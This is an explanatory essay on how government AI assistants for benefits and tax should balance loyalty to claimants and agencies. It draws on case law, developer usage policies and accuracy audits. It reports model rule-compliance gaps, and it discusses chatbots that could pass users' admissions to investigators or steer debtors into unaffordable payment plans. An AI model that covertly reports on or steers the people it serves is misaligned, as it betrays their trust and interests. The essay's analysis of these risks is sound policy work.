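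On this view the assistant owes the claimant and the taxpayer the same honest account. It would go through the *Crake* questions and explain which answers suggest a couple and which a single person, and it would give a fraud investigator the same explanation. It would mention that a joint claim can pay more or less than a single one. It would ask the claimant only for facts relevant to the legal test and give her a copy of whatever it recorded, so that either side could later prove what it had told her.

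British judges have described good benefits administration in similar terms. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), Baroness Hale called it a cooperative process of investigation in which the department knows which questions to ask and the claimant supplies the facts.

Seth Davis, in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), doubts the analogy between public officials and private fiduciaries. Private fiduciary law works because a judge can tell whose interests a trustee should serve. Officials serve a public whose members disagree, under statutes with several competing purposes, so a duty of loyalty to everyone gives a court little to enforce. A chatbot also raises a more practical problem, because the agency usually writes the guidance it relies on, and what it presents as the law is then the agency's interpretation.

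Davis's point weakens as the rules become more specific. An assistant needs no theory of the public good to tell someone about a right of appeal or a deadline. For the vaguer couple test, the assistant could cite tribunal decisions against the department as well as those in its favor. An agency that refused to include the decisions against it would have trouble calling its assistant impartial.

### Loyalty that depends on the role

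Whose interests a government assistant should serve may depend on which job it does. In the benefits system, a general guide owes everyone accurate information, a caseworker owes the claimant a correct and fair decision, and an advocate owes the claimant loyalty and confidentiality.

This view rests on the idea that a helper's duties follow from what it has taken on and what the other person reasonably believes it to be. It also holds that a fair system needs all three jobs, but that nobody can do all three for the same claimant at once. An assistant should therefore have one role and make it obvious.

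As a guide, the assistant would explain the couple test without asking the claimant about her boyfriend, and would keep nothing that identifies her. As a caseworker, it would warn her that it was collecting evidence, as the clinicians' rules require of an examiner, before asking about the tenancy and the bills and recording her answers. As an advocate, it would ask the same questions and more, in confidence, and help her present the strongest honest account.

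The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum is wary of this kind of reasoning. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), he discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then the revolutionaries who guillotined him. Sanson could say that he was only doing his job. Applbaum argues that an act that wrongs someone still wrongs them when a professional role calls for it. "I am only the guide" could become a similar excuse for an assistant that leaves a claimant unaware of help that would save her home. The state also assigns the roles, and it can pay for a guide and a caseworker without paying for an advocate.

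Software blurs the roles further because a chat window can change from guide to caseworker between two messages, whereas a human caseworker sits in a particular office. The British plan to pass users from GOV.UK Chat to a department's own agent would create this kind of handover.

A clear announcement before the claimant gives any facts would solve most of the handover problem. The lack of an advocate is harder to fix. Role-based loyalty does condemn a system without one, as its defenders can say, but that doesn't help a claimant who needs an advocate now. Until claimants have advocates, the guide probably has to do more than explain, at the very least by pointing them to a charity or law centre with room to take their case.

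### Understanding a rule and evading it

Whichever view an agency takes, it will worry that explaining the couple test also teaches people how to cheat it. Lawyers have long had this problem. Under Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not help with conduct she knows is criminal or fraudulent, but may discuss the legal consequences of any course of action a client proposes.

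Suppose the claimant then asks whether three nights would make a difference. She is trying to understand the rule, and the assistant should answer. She might next ask whether she would still count as single if he stopped paying half her rent and spent the working week at his own place. This is planning, since she proposes to change the facts, not to lie about them, and people are as free to arrange their lives with benefit rules in mind as they are with tax rules. If she asks what to write so that the department thinks he lives elsewhere when he doesn't, she wants help with a false account, and no version of the assistant should give it.

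The same information serves all three purposes. A claimant who knows that shared bills count against her also knows which bills to hide. But the rule is public, and an agency that keeps it vague mostly hurts honest claimants, who then report too much or too little by accident. The important distinction is whether the assistant is helping her with the true facts or with invented ones. The department does have good reason to withhold its detection methods, such as the list of databases it checks, because they would not help her work out whether she is in a couple.

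### What AI developers allow a government to do

Agencies often rent the underlying model, and its developer limits what they can instruct it to do. GOV.UK Chat runs on a Claude model from Anthropic. The central document on these limits is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released it in January 2026 and uses it directly in training.

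Anthropic distinguishes operators, who build a product on Claude, from users, who talk to it. It describes operators as "companies and individuals", with no mention of governments. But it assigns these roles by a party's place in the conversation, not by the kind of entity it is, so a benefits department would count as an operator. Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer and follow restrictive instructions, even unexplained ones, if they could plausibly have a legitimate business reason. In Anthropic's example, an airline forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, and Claude should assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and comply.

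A department could therefore confine Claude to official guidance and forbid it to comment on individual cases. It could not use Claude against the basic interests of the people it talks to. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default:

- tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere
- avoid deceiving them in ways that could cause real harm, or manipulating them against their own interests
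- admit to being an AI when they sincerely ask
- give emergency or basic safety information when a life is at risk
- refuse to take part in clearly illegal actions against them, such as unauthorised data collection
- treat them with basic dignity

An instruction never to mention appeals would test these rules. The department could give a legitimate reason, such as not wanting a chatbot to give legal advice. However, Anthropic makes an exception for instructions that would require Claude to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests, and missing an appeal deadline would surely damage a claimant's interests. At a minimum, Claude should tell the claimant that it can't discuss how to challenge a decision and that she should ask someone else.

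The protection against illegal acts is weaker when a state deploys the assistant than when a shop does. A shop that secretly passed its chats to the police might well break data protection law. A government department may have a statute that allows it to do the same, and if it doesn't, the government can ask Parliament for one.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bears more directly on the claimant's question. The revised version is effective from 12 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. If a product built on Claude advises someone on her legal rights or obligations, a qualified person must review the advice before it reaches her, and the operator must tell her that AI produced it. The same requirements apply to decisions about eligibility for benefits. A general explanation of the law is exempt if it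 doesn't apply the law to her circumstances.

Claude may therefore tell the claimant that there is no fixed number of nights and list the questions officials consider. A qualified reviewer would first have to check advice such as "From what you've told me, you should report him", and a chatbot that answers in seconds cannot easily offer that review. In practice, Anthropic's standard terms steer a government chatbot towards giving general guidance. The terms also favour the claimant, because where the law permits, the operator can skip human review of a wholly favourable decision, such as continuing her benefit, but not of a decision to cut it.

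Anthropic also forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including decisions to investigate someone. An assistant that flagged the claimant to fraud investigators would probably break this rule if the inquiry could end in prosecution. A routine check that she is getting the right amount is harder to classify. The ban covers only the use of Claude, so it would not by itself stop a human investigator from reading a saved transcript.

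Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions by contract for "certain governmental customers", according to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its policy does not commit it to publishing those contracts. It also excludes some specialised models from the full constitution. The claimant therefore can't tell from the published rules alone which ones protect her.

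OpenAI's system is more openly hierarchical. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks root rules, which nobody can override, above OpenAI's system-level instructions, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. A benefits department would be the developer. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to this ranking.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument is decent for shopping assistants, but it fails for a benefits department, which has no competitors. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its own products for a more transparent experience. ChatGPT could explain the couple test to the claimant, but it could not accept her declaration or tell her what the department has on file.

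One of OpenAI's root rules does help her. The model may not take it upon itself to enforce the law, and OpenAI specifically rules out autonomous whistleblowing, so the model should not report her on its own initiative. But if an agency instructs the model to record and forward admissions, the model would be following the developer rather than pursuing its own goal, and OpenAI does not clearly rule that out. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That addresses OpenAI's own commercial incentive, but not a benefits department's incentive to save money when claimants give up.

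The developer's interests matter too. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, points out that Anthropic generally puts its own interests ahead of those of operators and users. He also complains, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that it is unclear where the company's more specific guidelines come from and how they rank against one another. Models also don't always follow the rules. In its own tests, OpenAI found that compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. An agency would be wise to run cases like the claimant's through its assistant many times before relying on either company's document.

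Both companies design their assistants to serve the operator by default, with a minimum of protection for the user. An agency that wants an even-handed assistant has to write that into its instructions.

### Where the views agree and where they part

None of the four views allows the assistant to tell the claimant that four nights automatically make her and her boyfriend a couple, or that she can't challenge a decision. Even strict loyalty to the government doesn't permit this. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the elected government, but it also forbids them to deceive or knowingly mislead people. Parliament gave her the right to appeal, and a department that hid it would undermine the source of its own authority. All four views also forbid the assistant to help her invent an address for her boyfriend.

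The three kinds of assistant would differ in the **strategic advice** they give. Suppose she mentions that he has his own tenancy. An agency-first assistant would leave it to an official to ask for proof. An impartial one would tell her that the tenancy agreement is useful evidence and that a shared bank account would count the other way. An advocate could go further and advise her to volunteer nothing beyond what the department asks for or the law requires her to report. A department's own assistant shouldn't advise her to withhold information in this way, but she should be able to get such advice from someone else.

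**Volunteered options** divide the views less than one might expect. The claimant asked only about declaring her boyfriend. If he has just lost his job, a joint claim could raise the payment by £242 a month, but she can't ask about that if she doesn't know it's possible. Both a user-first and an impartial assistant should bring it up. An agency-first assistant would wait for instructions, but ministers often want people to claim what they are due, which is part of the official case for GOV.UK Chat. The views differ more when the option costs the department money and no minister has promised it to anyone.

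The sharpest disagreement is over whether the assistant should report a user's admissions. Suppose she types that he moved in last March and that she never told anyone. An agency-first assistant would pass this on to the department. A user-first assistant would keep it confidential, explain how to correct her claim, and urge her to get advice soon. Impartiality can support either side. Other taxpayers are out of pocket, which favours reporting, but reporting would also treat claimants unequally, because the department would catch people who asked for help and miss those who kept quiet.

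The role-based answer is the most workable here. A general guide should not store the admission under her name or forward it, but should tell her how to report the change herself. A caseworker agent may record it only if it warned her before its first question. The department would miss some cases of fraud this way, though probably not many, since claimants who learn that the chatbot reports them will stop telling it things.

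## Information, advice and who bears the cost of errors

A general guide explains the rules and leaves claimants to apply them. How useful it is depends on how well claimants can apply the rules and what happens to them if the explanation is wrong.

### One question, three answers

A 67-year-old woman in Los Angeles receives food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. She spends $30 a month on buses to the hospital and asks whether she can deduct the fares, because a lower countable income means a higher benefit.

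*Information* states a rule. She would learn that a household can deduct medical costs above $35 a month, including transport, for a member who is 60 or older or disabled. This is correct, but she would probably conclude that her $30 doesn't count and give up.

*Advice* means applying the rule to her circumstances and recommending what to do. An adviser would ask what else she spends on her health. If she pays $75 a month for prescriptions and dental work, her costs come to $105 and she can deduct $70. SNAP generally cuts the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of net income, so the deduction would usually be worth at least $21 a month. The adviser would tell her to report all these costs and keep the receipts.

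*Advocacy* means taking her side in dealings with the agency. An advocate would send the receipts to the county and, if the county refused the deduction, ask for a hearing and argue her case there.

The line between information and advice is less firm than agencies tend to suggest. "If you are over 60, fares count" is general information, but a chatbot that asks a user's age and then shows only the rule for over-60s has begun to apply the rule for that user. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has enabled GOV.UK Chat to ask clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous, which is sensible but also moves the chatbot a little closer to giving advice.

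### Why agencies stop at information

In *Automated Agencies* (2023), the law professors Blank and Osofsky studied how American federal agencies use chatbots and similar tools to explain the law. In autumn 2021 they conducted ten interviews with officials, including staff at the immigration service that runs Emma and at the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Officials who ran tools like Emma stressed that the tools never told users what to do or whether they were eligible.

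There are practical reasons for this. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking can't look at the person's file, and good advice often depends on a fact the person didn't think to mention. A wrong statement about someone's own case also sounds more like a promise than a wrong statement about the rules does. Developers' licensing terms for their models are another reason.

Someone who learns from a chatbot that a trip abroad is safe may well book the trip without filling in a form. This makes it hard to accept what some officials told Blank and Osofsky, that users did not really rely on the tools because people only take a legal position when they fill in a form.

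The officials were also confident that their content was accurate. One said that none of it "could ever be inaccurate", since lawyers had approved every answer, and that the worst the software could do was pick the wrong one. That defence has since weakened, because GOV.UK Chat writes a new answer each time and nobody can approve the wording in advance. Its filter has to catch any advice in each draft.

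### Accurate answers that leave out what matters

Blank and Osofsky use the word *simplexity* for when an agency presents complicated law as if it were simple, without changing the law itself. In usability tests, agencies found that people asked follow-up questions that the first answer had already covered. They concluded that users don't read much, so they cut material from the answers, including exceptions.

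In their best example, a permanent resident of the United States wants to spend eight months abroad nursing a sick relative. She asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave for that long. Emma replies that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status, which is true. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the period of continuous residence, normally five years, that she needs to become a citizen, unless she can persuade the immigration service otherwise. That warning is on a page she can reach only through a link about something else. A lawyer would ask whether she hopes to become a citizen.

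The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant takes the user through a fixed series of questions and ends with a screen headed "Answers". Blank and Osofsky found it reliable on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but less so when the law depended on someone's circumstances. They imagine a student with a swimming scholarship that requires her to stay fit, compete and perhaps help with fundraising. Her parents must enter how much of the scholarship was "payment for services", a legal term that looks like ordinary English. They reasonably choose "All", and the tool's answer is that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would keep paying it when the student could not take part, and the tool has no question about that.

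Simplification can also make the law look more generous than it is. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) gives an example from Blank and Osofsky's later book, in which an employee asks whether the cost of a business degree is deductible. The tool's reply suggests that it is, then adds that employees can no longer deduct education expenses under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. A hurried reader could easily miss that last sentence, which reverses the rest of the answer.

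None of this makes a short answer worse than no answer, since most people will not read the tax code and many cannot get through to an official by phone. But people often don't learn about the exceptions unless they have a good lawyer. Paid help only partly closes this gap. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers what they would consult on a client's question, 85 mentioned the IRS's website or its informal guidance, such as publications and form instructions.

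### How often the answers are right

GDS reports that the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a version in the app 2,670 questions over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools graded a sample of the answers, including those to 1,338 questions from the app. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of those graded inaccurate did answer part of the question.

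The 90% accuracy figure leaves out people who got no answer. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, then out of every 100 such questions, about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get no answer.

GDS graded its own product against the government's guidance, so an answer that repeats a simplification in the guidance counts as accurate. Emma's answer about the eight-month trip would probably have been graded accurate too.

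The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has tested general-purpose models on similar questions. It used software to generate more than 22,000 queries of the kind citizens ask and compared the models' replies with GOV.UK. The models were generally accurate but inconsistent, and some answers were badly wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B replied that a pregnant woman could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it does not exist. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B misstated who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models answer more briefly, which is a problem for agencies that want short answers.

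These results don't cover GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from official pages. GDS says GOV.UK Chat outperforms widely used consumer assistants on government questions. The generated queries are also probably tidier than what a worried claimant would type.

Human staff also make errors. Between February and May 2025, auditors called the Canadian tax authority's contact centres 167 times and asked general questions. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, staff accurately answered 17% of questions on individual tax, 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. Callers who wanted to speak to someone waited about half an hour on average.

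The auditors also tried Charlie, the tax authority's chatbot. It answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five of six correctly, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Two out of six is a higher rate than 17%, but six questions are far too few to support the comparison. A standard 95% confidence interval for Charlie's true accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%. The tax authority's own tests had found Charlie to be 70% accurate, and a chatbot with that accuracy would still get two or fewer of six questions right about 7% of the time.

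The tax authority replaced this version with a generative one in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the new version scored about 90% in the agency's tests before release. The agency conceded it could not determine accuracy in real use without reviewing every transcript, although a random sample would give a good estimate.

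There is little independent evidence on the new version. According to a summary of the article *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, tax expert Joseph Devaney held nine test conversations and found one plainly wrong answer. He also found that the chatbot struggled with vague prompts. One wrong answer in nine conversations is compatible with 90% accuracy, but also with much higher or lower accuracy.

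The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). Even if 90% of its answers were correct and complete, about 65,000 would have been wrong or incomplete in a single tax season.

Another Canadian project has reported better results. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three trials of AI Answers, a service that draws only on government websites, and reports accuracy of 94% on 1,763 questions, 95% on 2,866 and 96.7% on 3,222. These are also an agency's figures for its own tool, but they suggest that accuracy above 90% is possible.

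### When the reader cannot spot the mistake

Agencies usually tell users to check what a chatbot says. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how well people with some knowledge of benefits can do this. They recruited 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question.

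The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, rather than using a live chatbot, so that they could set the accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. Their bus-fare question is the one the woman in Los Angeles asked, and its answer changes if the client is younger and not disabled.

Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate got about 76% right, and those with one that was 53% to 73% accurate got 57% right. The caseworkers often ignored good suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

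Incorrect suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by about half. On the 35 questions the researchers used to measure this, caseworkers answered 38% correctly without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with an incorrect one. If a share *p* of the suggestions is correct, their expected score is 73*p* + 18.5(1 − *p*). That exceeds 38 when *p* is above about 0.36, so a chatbot that is wrong more than half the time can still raise the average score on questions this hard.

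On easy questions, by contrast, caseworkers got 75% right unaided. A correct suggestion raised this to 85%, but an incorrect one cut it by about two-thirds. By the same calculation, a chatbot has to be right more than 80% of the time to help with easy questions. This threshold is rough because this part of the study had only four such questions. The results still show how an assistant can raise average accuracy while misleading people who would have answered correctly without it.

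The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, yet their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Most claimants know less about the rules than caseworkers do. A reminder to check the source is useful, but it is a weak safeguard for someone who can't tell which part of the answer might be wrong.

### In the United States, the user usually pays

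In spring 1945 the Merrill brothers, who farmed in Idaho, applied for federal crop insurance. They told the local committee that they were reseeding most of their winter wheat land with spring wheat, and the committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought then destroyed most of it. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation refused to pay because a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, excluded reseeded wheat.

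In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the corporation, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. Justice Jackson, in dissent, called it absurd to assume that every farmer knows what the Federal Register contains.

The Court was stricter still in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, had asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him a rule that Congress had already changed. He took extra work as a school bus driver, went over the new limit and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993. The Court held that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where Congress has authorised them, so an official's mistake could not entitle him to the money.

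The majority also feared that agencies would give the public less information if they were bound by every error. This is a serious argument for chatbots. An agency bound by every sentence its chatbot produces might switch it off, and people who can't get through by phone would lose the most. Still, the rule put the whole loss on Richmond, who had asked the right office and believed its answer, even though the Navy could have corrected its handout at almost no cost.

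A taxpayer who follows an overgenerous answer likewise owes the tax and interest if the IRS finds the error, and may also owe penalties. Cauble notes that the IRS can waive penalties for people who relied on its wrong oral advice, depending on the facts. A taxpayer who followed an answer that was too strict, such as the swimmer's parents, does not get extra time to amend a return because of it. SNAP users face a similar risk, since states generally have to recover overpaid benefits even when the agency caused the mistake.

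Canadian taxpayers seem to be in much the same position. The radio station CJME reported tax lawyer David Rotfleisch's view that people who file incorrectly after bad advice from a contact centre have no legal recourse.

### Duties to advise and to assist

Section 14 of the first book of the German Social Code entitles everyone to advice on their rights and duties under the code, and the body responsible for the benefit must give it. Other sections cover general information for the public, so publishing a good leaflet does not fulfil the duty to advise. German courts have extended this duty to some cases where the claimant has not asked for advice. If an official working on a case can see an option that any sensible claimant would obviously take, the official must mention it.

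The Federal Social Court has also developed a remedy for bad advice, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, or claim to restoration. The claimant has to show that:

- the benefits body breached a duty to her, such as the duty to advise
- the breach cost her a benefit or some other social right
- the body can put this right by an act that the law allows

She does not have to prove fault. If wrong advice made her miss a deadline, the body can treat her application as if it had arrived in time. It cannot pay a benefit that the statute rules out, or treat events in her life as if they had not happened. Richmond would probably have failed under this remedy too, because he had earned too much. In Germany he could have sued for damages instead, but he would have had to prove fault.

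The duty can extend to benefits that another body administers, as a 2018 Federal Court of Justice case shows. A mother had applied for basic welfare support for her disabled son. The welfare office paid it, but for years nobody mentioned that he might also qualify for a disability pension. He sued for about €50,000. The court held that the office should have told the mother to seek advice about a pension, and sent the case back to the lower court. A chatbot that correctly explained welfare support but didn't mention pensions would have failed him in the same way.

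British law offers some protection after an error, although the benefits department has the power to recover overpayments it caused. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court found that the department had acted unlawfully in pursuing a woman for more than £8,000 of Universal Credit. Officials had assured her that she was entitled to the money, and it helped her case that she had asked them and could prove what they said.

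The United States imposes a stronger duty in one large benefits system. Section 5103A of title 38 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 2000, requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to make reasonable efforts to help claimants obtain the evidence they need. The department must keep searching for federal records until it finds them or is reasonably certain that they don't exist or that further searching would be futile. It must also arrange a medical examination when it needs one to decide a disability claim. It can stop helping if there is no reasonable possibility that its help would support the claim.

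This goes well beyond providing information, and an AI agent could do part of the work, such as requesting hospital records. But the department still does not have to pay for wrong advice. In *McTighe v. Brown* (1994), the court that hears veterans' appeals followed *Richmond* and refused to award benefits on that basis.

### What agencies could promise

Blank and Osofsky propose a compromise in which an agency would be bound by answers that are the same for every user, provided they don't conflict with the law. Answers that depend on what the user typed would not bind the agency, since a user could enter false facts to get the answer they want. A user who reasonably relied on either kind of answer would have a defence against penalties.

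Cauble doubts that the line is drawn in the right place. The Interactive Tax Assistant looks personal, but the IRS wrote every question and every possible answer, so the agency can foresee what each user will see. Users also have more reason to trust the tool because it looks personal. A generative assistant is different because the agency cannot predict its replies.

She compares these tools with the IRS's letter rulings, in which taxpayers pay a fee, set out all the relevant facts and receive an answer they can generally rely on. A chatbot could not offer that much certainty, but protection for its users could also depend on honest disclosure. Blank and Osofsky want users to be able to download a dated record of their questions and the tool's answers, and want agencies to keep a public archive of changes to those answers. The user's own copy is especially important with a generative assistant,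 because the same question may produce different wording the next day.

An agency that supplied such a record could waive penalties for anyone who had given the assistant true facts and followed its answer. This would cost little if the assistant was as accurate in use as in testing. The waiver would not help someone who never claimed a benefit because the assistant's answer was wrong, and under *Richmond* an American agency could not compensate them unless Congress had authorised the payment.

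## Help and enforcement in the same system: welfare and tax

The Navy staff who misinformed Charles Richmond about his pension made an honest mistake and had nothing to gain from it. The same is harder to assume when the agency offering help also collects the user's debts or can stop her benefit. The IRS runs a chatbot for people who owe it tax, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is building an AI work assistant whose users will include jobseekers whose payments the department can cut.

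This is *role mixing*, in which one agency or system both helps a person and checks, collects from or sanctions that person. Role separation keeps the two jobs apart in medicine, at least in principle. A tax or benefits agency cannot fully separate them, because the law gives it both. An AI assistant can make the conflict worse in three ways:

- **Steering users.** The assistant makes the option that the agency prefers easier to choose than one that would suit the user better. It can do this without telling her anything false.
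- **Passing on conversations.** What a user types while asking for help reaches the staff who investigate or punish people, or a program that picks cases for them.
- **Counting avoided calls as success.** The agency judges the assistant by how many people it keeps off the phone. Someone who gives up then looks the same in the figures as someone who got an answer.

### The IRS collection assistants

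The IRS's Automated Collection System deals with people who have unpaid tax or missing returns. It offers them several tools:

- A scripted chatbot, launched in December 2021, gives preprogrammed answers in English and Spanish. It explains notices and helps people make one-off payments, and it does not use generative AI.
- In live chat, the taxpayer exchanges messages with a member of staff. Since 2019, staff have been able to discuss the accounts of people who prove their identity, and to set up payment plans for them.
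- Two voice bots answer the phone. One handles common questions. The other, introduced in June 2022, checks the caller's identity and lets her make a payment or set up a payment plan without speaking to anyone.

The IRS wants its chat tools to direct taxpayers to online or self-help tools instead of its phone line, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. That goal is reasonable for someone who only wants to pay a bill, but riskier for someone who can't afford to pay it.

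### A debtor who cannot afford a payment plan

Suppose a woman in Ohio owes the IRS $9,000 and takes home $2,800 a month. She spends $1,700 on rent and utilities, $800 on food, clothing and household goods, $400 on her car and $150 on health care. That comes to $3,050, so she is already $250 short each month. Assume the IRS would accept all of these costs as necessary.

She calls about a letter demanding payment, and the voice bot offers her a plan. The IRS generally lets people who owe up to $50,000 pay over as long as 72 months without fully disclosing their finances. Over 72 months, $9,000 comes to $125 a month before interest and penalties. She agrees, and is now $375 short each month. Over a year that is $4,500, which she has to cover by borrowing or going without something. If she misses payments, the IRS can cancel the plan and start taking money from her wages or bank account.

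She could have asked the IRS for *currently not collectible* status, which suspends most collection if she shows that paying would leave her unable to meet basic living costs. The debt remains. The IRS can still keep her tax refunds, and it can start collecting again if her income rises. At 7% interest, plus the usual late-payment penalty of half a percent a month, the debt would grow by about $1,170 in the first year if all of it is unpaid tax. But the IRS generally has only ten years to collect a tax debt, and that period keeps running while collection is suspended.

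The plan may be better for someone who expects a better-paid job in two months, since it reduces the debt. Finding out means asking about her income and rent, and the plan is quick to set up partly because it doesn't require those questions.

A voice bot can steer callers toward payment plans without anyone intending it. TIGTA lists payments and payment plans among the voice bot's self-service functions, but not hardship status. It did not test the voice bots, so it is unclear how many callers who might qualify for hardship status the bots put on plans.

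The problem predates the bots. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers from within the IRS, estimated from 2018 data that around 40% of people who set up streamlined payment plans with the collection function had incomes below their allowable living costs. The Advocate has urged the IRS to identify such people automatically by comparing the income data it already holds with its standard allowances. A voice bot could use that comparison to tell them about hardship status before offering a plan. The IRS would collect less in the short run, but its rules already provide for this relief.

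Ukraine's plan for Diia.AI to pay small fines automatically would steer people in a similar way, since contesting a fine would still take effort.

### What the auditors found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in June 2026 that the IRS had made live chat permanent a year earlier without assessing whether it worked, and had no performance measures for its collection chat tools. Officials had credited the chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines but had done no analysis that could support this.

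The most striking figure concerns live chat with staff, not the scripted chatbot. TIGTA counted 635,684 reported live chats from February 2023 to December 2024 and classed 54% of them as unresolved:

| Outcome | Chats | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, or referred to another part of the IRS | 290,181 | 46% |
| Taxpayer left before reaching staff | 136,838 | 22% |
| Either side left, or the connection failed | 127,288 | 20% |
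| Staff told the taxpayer to phone | 81,377 | 13% |

The IRS leaves out people who quit before reaching staff, and on that basis about 42% of chats were unresolved. Neither percentage is reliable, because the total is a count of the codes staff entered when closing chats, and there were 22,628 more codes than chats. Some staff entered several codes for one chat, and others entered none. The same reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three.

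The IRS calls the successful outcome "resolved or deflected", a category that includes both debtors whose problems staff solved and debtors whom staff sent to another office. Even with perfect data, the IRS could not tell from the 46% figure how many people it had helped.

The number of people who left before reaching staff tripled, from 33,781 in 2023 to 103,057 in 2024, although the 2023 figure excludes January. IRS managers thought long waits might be one reason for unresolved chats. By July 2025 the number of staff on live chat had fallen from 159 to 127, which probably made waits longer. If the woman in Ohio gives up, interest continues to build and the IRS can move on to taking her wages.

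The auditors tested the scripted chatbot separately. Of 206 routes through its menus, 29 led to answers that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. The chatbot was much less reliable when users typed a question, as it failed to recognise 44 of 53 terms or gave an insufficient response. It answered some terms with computer code, and it did not recognise "Debit Card" even though it is a tool that helps people pay.

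At the end of a session, the chatbot asks whether its information was helpful and thanks users for helping to improve the service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found its chatbots unhelpful. That figure presumably comes from other surveys, so it is weak evidence about the collection chatbot.

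The IRS accepted all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and reports that it has fixed the broken links, but it has not yet chosen its performance measures. Useful measures would include how many payment plans last at least a year and how many people with incomes below their living costs end up on one. The IRS's measurement problems extend beyond chat. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) names the agency's failure to accurately measure the quality of its phone service as one of taxpayers' ten most serious problems.

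DWP also has an assistant that asks callers why they are ringing, then sends them to self-service or to an adviser. DWP's published description gives the assistant's aims as reducing effort for callers and "better protecting the public purse". Both aims are legitimate, but they may conflict when a caller is entitled to more money.

### How conditionality works

*Conditionality* means that a benefit depends on the claimant's conduct. In Universal Credit, the claimant agrees to a list of work-related tasks called the *claimant commitment*. A *work coach*, an official in a jobcentre, helps her find work and checks that she does these tasks.

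How much a claimant has to do depends partly on her earnings. *Found Anything Yet* (2025), a report on claimants and work coaches, gives the thresholds at the time. A single person who earned less than £892 a month, or a couple who earned less than £1,437, had to meet a work coach regularly. The requirements end once earnings reach a higher level, usually the pay for 35 hours a week at the National Living Wage.

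A claimant who misses an appointment without a good reason can receive a sanction. For a first failure, she generally loses her standard allowance until she complies and for seven more days. An allowance of £425 a month is about £14 a day, so if she attends a new appointment ten days later, she loses 17 days' money, or roughly £240. If she refuses a job without good reason, she can lose 91 days' allowance the first time, or about £1,270.

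The work coach normally refers the case to another official, called a decision maker, who considers the claimant's explanation and decides whether to impose the sanction. This partly separates the roles, but the coach's notes are often important evidence. According to Benefits and Work's *Government denies bots will dish out UC sanctions*, an earlier government briefing proposed automating "administrative elements" of the process, such as messages to people who miss meetings. DWP denied that it planned to automate the sanctions themselves or let work coaches apply them.

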